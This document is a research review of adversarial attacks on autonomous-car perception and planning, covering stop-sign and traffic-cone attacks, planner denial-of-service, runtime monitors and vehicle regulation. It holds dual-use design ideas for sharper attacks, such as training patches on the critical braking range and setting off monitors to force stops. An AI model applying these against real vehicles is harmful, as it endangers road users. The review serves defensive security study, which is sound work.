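Simulator studies often combine several of these measures into a driving score. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, use the common version from CARLA,

$$DS = R \times \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j},$$

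where $R$ is route completion in per cent and $n_j$ is the number of offences of type $j$. Each offence multiplies the score by a penalty $p_j$, which is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for a stop sign.

A car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle and runs a red light gets a driving score of 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42, the same as a car that drives perfectly for 42 per cent of the route and then stops for good. Readers therefore can't tell a crash from a denial of service by the driving score alone, so a study should report route completion and infractions separately.

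*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts a car as "blocked" if it improperly stands still for an extended time, and records timeouts for individual traffic situations and for the whole route. It treats a frozen car as a minor disruption and a car that leaves the road as a severe one.

### Accuracy and safety can move separately

In a 2021 comparison of accuracy and driving safety, Zhang and colleagues attacked DSGN and Stereo R-CNN, two detectors that estimate 3D positions from a pair of cameras. They passed the detections from 600 recorded street scenes to a planner, which looked for a path to a point 15 metres ahead in the same lane or a neighbouring one. The software then checked whether the planned path would cause a collision.

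Their collision rate $m_{cls}$ covers only the scenes in which the planner found a path, and $m_{suc}$ is the share of scenes in which it did. The safe driving rate combines the two:

$$m_{saf} = (1 - m_{cls})\,m_{suc}.$$

The table shows results for staying in lane, in per cent. The average precision is for the easiest class of objects.

| Detector and attack | Average precision | Path found | Collision rate | Safe driving rate |
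|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSGN, none | 70.94 | 96.5 | 0.7 | 95.8 |
| DSGN, weak perturbation of the whole image | 21.99 | 96.7 | 0.7 | 96.0 |
| Stereo R-CNN, none | 56.47 | 96.4 | 1.1 | 95.3 |
| Stereo R-CNN, patch in the direction of travel | 47.82 | 57.5 | 4.7 | 54.7 |

The perturbation reduced DSGN's precision by more than two-thirds but had no visible effect on driving. Two in five drives failed when the patch was used against Stereo R-CNN, even though it reduced that detector's precision by less than a sixth.

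Nearly all the false objects the perturbation created were beside the road, outside the planned path. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the road surface is harder to turn into an object because its texture is plainer than the roadside's. When they replaced the roadside in the images with road texture, the false objects there disappeared. The patch created only a few false objects, but some of them blocked the lane.

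The patch raised the proportion of scenes with no usable path from 3.6 to 42.5 per cent, but planned collisions rose only from about 1 to 3 per cent of all scenes. A car that can find no path will probably stop, so the main effect was closer to a denial of service than to the crashes that "driving safety" suggests.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that precision and safety are "decoupled", which is slightly too strong, because their strongest perturbation raised the collision rate for right-hand lane changes with Stereo R-CNN from 3.3 to 11.3 per cent. Their experiment was also open-loop. They evaluated one planned path per scene, with randomly assigned vehicle speeds, so they couldn't tell whether the car would have recovered or done worse in the next second.

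### Why the car still stopped at hidden stop signs

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested five pairings of a published stop-sign attack with a detector. They printed the signs at full size, set them beside a real road and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4. From the videos they calculated how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. A simulated car with a standard tracker and a planner from Apollo then approached a stop sign while the software randomly discarded detections to match those rates.

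The detectors missed the attacked signs between 5.2 and 71.2 per cent of the time, averaged over distance. The car still never crossed the stop line in ten runs for each combination at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h).

Most of the misses happened at distances where they didn't prevent the car from stopping in time. Braking at 6 metres per second squared from 30 mph takes 15 metres, so the car only needs to detect the sign before it gets that close. Under one attack on YOLOv3, the detector still found the sign in 90.4 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, and the tracker registered it in time for the car to brake.

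The 71.2 per cent figure also overstates the attack's effect on the detector. It comes from an attack on YOLOv2, which in these videos couldn't detect even an ordinary stop sign beyond 20 metres. The miss rate for a sign with no attack, averaged in the same way, is 66.4 per cent, so most of the attack's measured success came from the detector's short range.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the approach of a real car. A sign of size $L$ at distance $D$ appears $s = fL/D$ pixels wide to a camera with focal length $f$ (in pixels). At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has size $s$ is therefore proportional to

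$$\frac{1}{s^2}.$$

As the car approaches, the sign takes twice as many frames to grow from 20 to 40 pixels as from 40 to 80. Earlier attacks trained on all sizes equally, which gives too much weight to the brief final approach. The redesigned attack uses a realistic distribution of sizes and trains only on the critical range, between the distance at which the car must start braking and the farthest distance at which the detector normally sees the sign.

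| Detector | Misses in the critical range, original attack | Misses, redesigned attack | Violations with redesigned attack at 25, 30 and 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 33.1% | 84.6% | 100%, –, – |
| YOLOv3 | 33.8% | 65.6% | 40%, 100%, – |
| YOLOv5 | 26.6% | 57.4% | 10%, 80%, 100% |

The original attacks caused no violations in any of these cases. For YOLOv2, the overall miss rate rose only from 71.2 to 87.8 per cent, but violations at 25 mph went from none to all. (The dashes mark speeds that the study leaves out, apparently because the car overran the line there without an attack. This conflicts with its main table, which gives no violations at any speed.)

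The reassuring result for the original attacks also depends on how hard the car brakes. With braking limited to 3.4 metres per second squared, the car needs 36 metres instead of 20 to stop from 35 mph. The original YOLOv5 attack hid the sign almost completely at that distance, and the car overran the line in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50 per cent with Autoware's. Both rates were zero with the harder braking.

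The finding also does not extend to pedestrians. An earlier attack, a printed T-shirt that hides its wearer from the detector, led to a collision in an average of 47 per cent of simulated runs without the redesign and 82 per cent with it.

The simulation may also have underestimated the risk to the car, because it discarded detections independently in each frame, while misses in real video are likely to cluster.

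### Cars that remember a sign

Commercial cars can have a much longer memory than an object tracker. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie et al., 2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four car models from best-selling US brands. The attacks were black-box, using patterns designed on public detectors.

The attacks worked in two of 30 combinations of sign, attack, public detector and car, a success rate of 6.67 per cent. The average in the original papers was 51.6 per cent. The cars weren't immune, since one function failed every time under one attack. The original paper on that attack had reported a success rate of less than 20 per cent for a comparable transfer.

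Wang and colleagues think one major reason is a design they call spatial memorization. Once a car with this design detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has driven past, no matter how long that takes. An object tracker typically discards this information within three seconds. They tested for spatial memorization by briefly showing a sign to a car, hiding the sign, waiting, and driving past the spot.

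With this memory, one detection is enough. Suppose the car has $n$ separate chances to detect a sign and an attack succeeds at each with probability $p$, independently. Hiding a real sign requires success every time, while inventing a sign requires it only once:

$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^n, \qquad P_{\text{invent}} = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 0.5$ and $n = 5$, hiding an object succeeds 3 per cent of the time and inventing one succeeds 97 per cent of the time. When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier attacks with measures that include the memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a reported 50 to 90 per cent to 6.6 per cent or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

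The memory offers less protection from a true denial of service, because an attack that blinds the camera for the whole approach leaves the system with no detection to store. The memory also makes a false sign harder to remove, and a remembered position is of little use for a pedestrian or a moving car. These systems mainly show signs to a driver, and the tests measured success by that display, not by whether the car braked.

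### Closed-loop results with stronger attacks

In CARLA, Sahu and colleagues attacked the cameras of Transfuser and Interfuser, two driving models that turn sensor data directly into steering, acceleration and braking. They used blur of the kind that sound waves can cause in an image stabiliser, coloured strips from electromagnetic interference, and false objects from *Steal Now, Attack Later*. The models' other sensors kept working.

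In the worst case, the driving score fell by 99 per cent. Attacking only some of the frames was enough to cause severe failures, which suggests that these models compensate for disrupted frames less well than a system with a separate tracker. The attackers needed no access to the models. However, the results come from a single route of 1,130 metres with heavy traffic, and it isn't clear from the fall in score whether the cars crashed repeatedly or hardly moved.

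The test also couldn't detect harm from delay. The simulator advanced in steps of 0.05 seconds and waited for the model's output before each one, so a model that took five seconds to respond would have driven just as well as a fast one. Testing a latency attack requires a simulator that keeps traffic moving while the software computes, or one that adds the measured delays, as in the SlowTrack test, which found a crash rate of 95 per cent.

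Hiding a single object can also cause a crash. *Novel Vulnerability Discoveries, Measurements, and Attack Designs for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Wang, 2024) describes a traffic cone shaped to evade both camera and LiDAR. In 100 simulated runs with Apollo, the car always hit the adversarial cone and never hit an ordinary one. Unlike the stop-sign attacks, this one was designed against the fusion system the car used. It is a targeted attack, though, and the rest of the object list could have been entirely correct.

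### Stopping a car that sees correctly

Attackers can also keep a car from driving normally without disturbing its perception. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) looks for situations in which ordinary objects make a planner far too cautious. It defines a "semantic denial of service" as turning a normal driving decision into an overly conservative one, so that the car fails to complete its journey or does much worse on it. This covers emergency stops, permanent stops, and giving up a turn or lane change that the route requires.

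A planner should stop for a box in its lane, so Wan and colleagues had to work out which stops are needless. They wrote rules for where an object can stand or move without giving the car a reason to change its decision. Their tool, PlanFuzz, varied the objects within those rules and measured how close the planner's code came to changing the decision. It kept the most promising arrangements and varied them again.

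PlanFuzz found nine flaws in three planners from Apollo and Autoware. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could keep it from its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. Three examples show how they work:

- Apollo adds a fixed safety margin to every stationary object, including those off the road. With objects on both sides of a narrow lane, the software can conclude that the car no longer fits.
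- At a junction where every road has a stop sign, Apollo lets earlier arrivals go first. It can mistake parked bicycles beside the road for waiting traffic and wait for them indefinitely.
- A car following closely behind can make Apollo treat the neighbouring lane as occupied and give up a lane change, even though that lane is empty.

Only one of the nine flaws looks like a programming error. The rest come from cautious settings or rules, which are hard to fix because a smaller margin could make the car less safe. Wan and colleagues suggest margins that shrink at low speed but leave the design to future work.

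UC Irvine (2022) announced that boxes, bicycles and traffic cones can make a driverless car halt abruptly, but the evidence from a physical car is more limited. For safety, a person drove the car past a cardboard box and a rubbish bin while it recorded LiDAR data, and the researchers then ran Autoware on the recording. Autoware detected both objects correctly, and its planner returned a stop decision in every frame. The permanent stops occurred in a simulator.

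In these cases the perception model detects every real obstacle, reports no false ones, and delivers its list on time, so it isn't incapacitated under the working criterion. The attack still denies the vehicle's service, because the passengers don't reach their destination. This puts it at the edge of the subject, although an attack on perception could exploit the same flaws. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* proposes doing so by placing false objects beside the road. The roadside phantoms that hardly affected driving in the 2021 experiment might therefore stop a car with a more cautious planner.

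### A crash compared with a stopped car

A single crash is usually far worse than a single stop, because injuries and deaths are irreversible, while a stopped car can drive on. This supports the ranking in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, which treats freezing as less severe than leaving the road. The ranking holds for a car park or a quiet street, but a sudden stop on a motorway exit can itself cause a collision. A test that ends when the attacked car stops won't count a later collision with another vehicle.

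A stopped car also affects people outside it. If a road's only lane in one direction carries 900 vehicles an hour, blocking it for ten minutes holds up about 150 of them. Wan and colleagues point out that drivers may use the oncoming lane to get past, and that an attacker could choose a road in front of a fire or police station.

Cars in a fleet that run the same software share its flaws, so an arrangement of objects that stops one car may stop every other car in the fleet that passes it. The operator could lose the use of its vehicles and the public's trust even if no one is injured. Wan and colleagues name an unscrupulous competitor as one possible attacker, and they also list political and financial motives like those behind attacks on websites.

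Wan and colleagues describe several incidents on public roads, none of them a known attack. In one, traffic cones that didn't block the road held up a driverless Waymo taxi for more than ten minutes, and other drivers had to go around it in the oncoming lane. Help from remote operators made the problem worse, and a roadside team had to come. The car's display showed the surroundings correctly, so Wan and colleagues suspect the planner, but Waymo published no official cause. In their closest example of deliberate exploitation, Waymo, Uber and Volvo reported that human drivers "bullied" their cautious cars, which takes no special equipment. One Waymo car had trouble pulling away from stop signs because passing drivers took advantage of its caution.

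## How can a car tell that its own detector has failed?

A car cannot measure its detector's precision and recall as it drives, because both require hand-drawn labels, which do not exist for the road ahead. An empty object list may mean that the road is empty or that the detector has failed. The car therefore needs a runtime monitor, software that looks for indirect signs of failure during the drive.

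### What a car can observe

Lateness is the easiest failure to recognise, because the car needs only a clock to compare the age of the detector's output with the deadline. This works unless an attacker can tamper with the timestamps, as in the DejaVu attack.

The simplest check is to count the detections, because suppression attacks remove them and floods add false ones. For floods, it is better to count the candidates that enter non-maximum suppression (NMS), since common software caps the final list at 300. TrackShield's alarm relies on similar counts inside the tracker. Counting can miss a failure when the number of detections is roughly normal, as in the Kang and Baek test, where nearly every box was wrong.

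| Signal | Suppression | False-positive flood | Late output | Attacks that leave it unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing time and age of output | Little change | Rises if the extra boxes slow NMS or the tracker | Rises | Patches that only hide objects |
| Number of detections | Falls | Rises | Often rises before NMS | Attacks that replace real objects with as many false ones |
| Consistency between frames | Objects vanish suddenly | Objects appear suddenly | No change if the list is correct | Attacks that build up slowly |
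| Agreement between sensors | The camera misses objects that LiDAR reports | The camera reports objects that LiDAR doesn't | Boxes of moving objects drift apart | Coordinated attacks on both sensors |
| Sharpness and brightness of the image | Changes if something blocks, blurs or dazzles the lens | Little change | No change | Most patches and small perturbations |

Checking the image itself works well for a narrow range of problems. Sahu and colleagues tested a standard focus measure, which estimates sharpness around each pixel, on images from a driving simulator. It detected every blurred image, but only 12 per cent of those with coloured strips from electromagnetic interference and none of those with false objects. It also flagged about 10 per cent of clean images.

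### Comparing each frame with an earlier one

*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) presents ADAV, a defence that relies on a street changing little in half a second. ADAV computes the mean squared difference between all 25,200 candidate detections that YOLOv5s produces for the current frame and those from half a second earlier, and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. The difference averaged 25.5 (standard deviation 6.2) between two clean frames and 46.9 (standard deviation 4.7) when a patch had appeared in the meantime.

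After an alarm, ADAV identifies the pixels that contributed most to the change, paints over the most suspicious regions in a neutral colour, and runs the detector again. Mu tested this on 100 driving videos and on copies with a digitally added patch. Under attack, mean average precision (mAP) was 0.22 without the defence and 0.36 with it. On clean video, the defence lowered mAP from 0.46 to 0.44.

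The alarm caught 95 per cent of frames with a patch wider than about a quarter of the picture, but only 52 per cent of frames with a smaller one. Mu gives no false-alarm rate. The accuracy of 88 per cent and precision of 83 per cent for the larger patches imply that roughly 19 per cent of clean frames set off the alarm. The timings suggest a lower rate, because ADAV added only 2 milliseconds per frame on clean video. Its second stage adds at least 34 milliseconds whenever it runs, so it can't have run on more than about 6 per cent of those frames.

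With a patch in view, the frame rate on the graphics card Mu used dropped from 63 to 20 frames per second. The defence recovers some of the missing objects, but each frame then takes 50 milliseconds, which misses a 33-millisecond deadline.

ADAV also needs a clean frame to compare with. It assumes that the first half-second of video is clean and afterwards uses its own stored outputs, including those it has repaired. In the test, patches appeared abruptly at a random size, whereas a roadside poster looks small at first and grows as the car approaches. ADAV misses about half of the frames with small patches. The outputs from the missed frames would become the reference for later ones, so the detector could fail gradually without a large change over any half-second.

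Mu argues that even a patch that changes over time would have to pass the consistency check, but didn't test ADAV against a patch designed to pass it. Mu also expects the first stage to detect other attacks that suddenly change the output, which could include floods, but the experiments covered only vanishing patches.

### Checking whether an object moves like its label

PercepGuard, presented in *That Person Moves Like A Car* by Man, Muller and colleagues, checks one object at a time. It uses a recurrent neural network, a type designed for sequences, to predict an object's class from its track alone, meaning the position, height and width of its box in each frame. Pedestrians, for instance, have tall, narrow boxes and usually move more slowly than cars. If the predicted class differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

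On recorded street scenes, PercepGuard detected up to 99 per cent of patch attacks, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent. Detection fell to 85.6 per cent when Man and colleagues tested attackers who knew its parameters and optimised their patches to fool both PercepGuard and the object detector. To pass a car off as a pedestrian, for example, such a patch also has to make the car's bounding box tall and narrow.

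Adding the vehicle's own speed and its speed relative to the object raised PercepGuard's detection rate to 99 per cent in simulated scenes. These speeds help because an object labelled as a pedestrian but keeping pace with traffic at 50 km/h is suspicious, whatever the shape of its bounding box. In experiments with a screen or projector on a moving vehicle, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks, including some by attackers who knew about the defence.

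These are the best results against informed attackers for any monitor discussed here, but they concern misclassification. When a detector misses an object from the start, the monitor has no track to check. A flood might produce tracks that move implausibly, but examining hundreds of them would add to the delay. And if the 5 per cent false-alarm rate applies to each track separately, ten genuine road users would set off at least one alarm about 40 per cent of the time.

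Man and colleagues also mention an earlier method that detects denial-of-service attacks on a camera by comparing views from several cameras. They say other kinds of camera attack can evade it.

### Comparing cameras as well as frames

AD², the monitor by Sahu and colleagues, makes both kinds of comparison without needing an object list. It takes images from three cameras with overlapping views, at the current and previous time steps. A small network condenses each image into 64 numbers. One transformer module then compares the three cameras, another compares the two time steps, and a final layer labels the current images as clean, blurred, striped or containing false objects.

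Sahu and colleagues ran their attacks in closed-loop simulation but tested the monitor on frames recorded from the same simulator. The monitor labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly, including 1,780 clean ones, and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics card.

Even with a perfect score on 1,780 clean samples, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3/1,780, or 0.17 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence by the statistical rule of three. At the simulator's 20 frames per second, that would be about 120 false alarms an hour.

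AD² was also trained on the same three attacks it was tested on, though on a different route. When Sahu and colleagues tried a method that flags anything unlike clean images, without training on the attacks, it partly separated the blurred images from clean ones but not those with strips or false objects. AD² may therefore miss an attack it hasn't seen before, and nobody has tested it on a patch that hides objects.

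Sahu and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about the monitor. They argue that evading it would take very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which are hard to produce amid background noise. This argument is reasonable for the blur and strip attacks, but it doesn't apply to their third attack, which edits the image digitally and could be optimised directly against the monitor.

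### Telling attacks apart by their side effects

In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) measured how attacks affect a small robot car. The car's neural network predicts a point to steer towards from its view of the track, rather than detecting objects. Each run had 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds of attack, and they repeated each attack ten times. The table shows the average changes, with steering in the car's own units.

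| Attack | Steering deviation | Processing time | Frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | – | – |
| False steering commands | 0.72 | +2% | Unchanged |
| False lane lines from a projector | 0.27 | −7% | +4% |
| Image perturbation, one step | 0.27 | +24% | −21% |
| Image perturbation, ten steps | 0.42 | +3,360% | −69% |
| Dropped frames | 0.08 | +25% | −75% |
| Delayed frames | 0.07 | +1,317% | −75% |

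Nguyen and colleagues conclude that each class of attack has distinctive effects. Timing attacks slow the frame rate but barely affect the steering, while projected lines disturb the steering but barely affect the frame rate. This suggests that a monitor could match its response to the type of attack, for example by discarding old frames during a timing attack and limiting sudden steering when lines are projected.

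Some of these signs come from how the researchers carried out the attacks. The ten-step perturbation raised processing time so much because the robot's own computer was calculating it during the drive. A pattern computed in advance and printed on a poster would not add that load. The measurements also varied widely around their averages. The increase for delayed frames had a standard deviation of 1,984 percentage points, larger than the average increase.

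The steering signal would be hard to use on a road. Nguyen and colleagues measured deviation from the average steering in an unattacked run on the same track. A car on an unfamiliar road has no unattacked run to compare with, and an ordinary bend would also register as a deviation. Nguyen and colleagues didn't build a monitor, so they report no detection or false-alarm rates. They leave attackers who try to imitate a normal fingerprint to future work.

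### How many false alarms are too many

A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per frame sounds low. But at 10 frames per second, a monitor checks 36,000 frames an hour and raises

$$36{,}000 \times 0.001 = 36$$

false alarms, or one every 100 seconds. If the car met one real attack in 1,000 hours of driving, there would be 36,000 false alarms for each real one. A monitor that stopped the car every time would make it unusable.

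Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces false alarms, but they probably cluster, because glare or a dirty lens affects many frames in succession. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 28,000 hours of driving. Suppose instead that each has a 50 per cent chance of being followed by another. The 36 false alarms an hour then form about 18 runs, a quarter of which last at least three frames, so the car still gets 4.5 false alarms an hour.

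Waiting for the third frame also delays the car's response, because that frame arrives 0.2 seconds after the first. A car at 25 metres per second travels 5 metres in that time. In the earlier braking example, the car could spare only slightly more than 0.2 seconds at that speed.

An intermittent attack would never trigger the rule. Sahu and colleagues blurred only one frame in 11, and the driving score of one of their two models still fell from 100 to 36. A rule such as "three alarms in the last 30 frames" would detect this pattern, but it would also raise more false alarms.

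### Using the monitor against the car

If a monitor's alarm makes the car stop, an attacker who wants to stop the car only has to set off the alarm, which may be easier than fooling the detector. A pattern that makes objects vanish for one frame and return in the next could be harmless to a planner with a good tracker but still look highly inconsistent to the monitor.

*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) shows that attackers can exploit another safeguard, the certifier. A certifier checks whether small changes to an input could alter a network's answer, and makes the system abstain if it can't rule this out. An attacker who tampers with the training data can use a chosen trigger to make the certifier abstain. The system must then use its fallback, which may be slow, expensive or dependent on a person. The paper concludes that the fallback must be able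 to handle the system's full load, because an attacker can trigger it consistently. Gu and colleagues also warn in their latency survey that a safety fallback can become a target.

In the worst case, every car on a street in a driverless fleet could request a remote operator at once. Nguyen and colleagues saw a small version of this problem on their robot, where dropped frames occasionally caused timeouts that triggered an emergency procedure and overrode normal driving.

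Without the monitor, the car could not react to a failed detector, so it is probably better to keep the monitor and make the first response mild. In the braking example, slowing from 90 to 72 km/h raised the number of frames the car could safely lose from 6 to 37. The car could use the extra time to check the LiDAR or wait for more evidence before deciding to stop. An attacker could still make the car slow down, but that does much less harm than making it stop in a motorway lane.

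### What the rules require

Vehicle rules mostly deal with poor sensing and deliberate attack in separate documents. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a strategy for detecting conditions that shorten the sensors' range and for responding to them, for example by slowing down or handing over to the driver. The driver normally has at least 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request, during which a car moving at 25 metres per second travels 250 metres. If the driver does not respond, the car must perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as coming to a stop. After a severe failure, the car may begin this manoeuvre at once. For cyber attacks, the regulation relies on UN Regulation 155.

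The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system has no fault but its design is inadequate for the situation. A camera detector that fails in low sun is a typical case. The standard excludes cyber security threats.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One is a global technical regulation, which countries write into their own law. The other is UN Regulation No. 185, under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It is not yet in force, and according to a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July, it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

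*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the fallback requirements. Some systems need a "fallback user", a person ready to take over. The system must check that this person is ready before handing over, and if nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state. Other systems must work without a fallback user. The drafters hadn't fully explored how the two types would differ in reaching a mitigated risk condition, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records an April proposal to delete an explanation of the difference from the text.

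The rules set few fixed tests. A co-chair of the drafting group explained, in session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service than on pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The manufacturer would presumably have to explain in its safety case how the car recognises a blind camera, and it could choose its own monitor and false-alarm rate.

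It is less clear whether the rules cover a hostile poster. AUTOCRYPT describes the new framework as consistent with Regulation 155 on cyber security. That regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, defines cyber security as protecting vehicles and their functions from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". Changing timestamps on the car's internal network clearly fits this definition. A poster is placed deliberately, but it affects detection through the camera's normal operation without tampering with any component, so it seems more like the low sun that ISO 21448 addresses.

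Draft guidance on reporting incidents under the new rules may slightly widen the definition. One proposal, listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers report any cyber security threat identified to a safety-relevant control unit. The earlier wording required the unit to be "compromised". Under the proposal, a poster known to blind a particular detector could arguably count as a threat before anyone had used it on a road.
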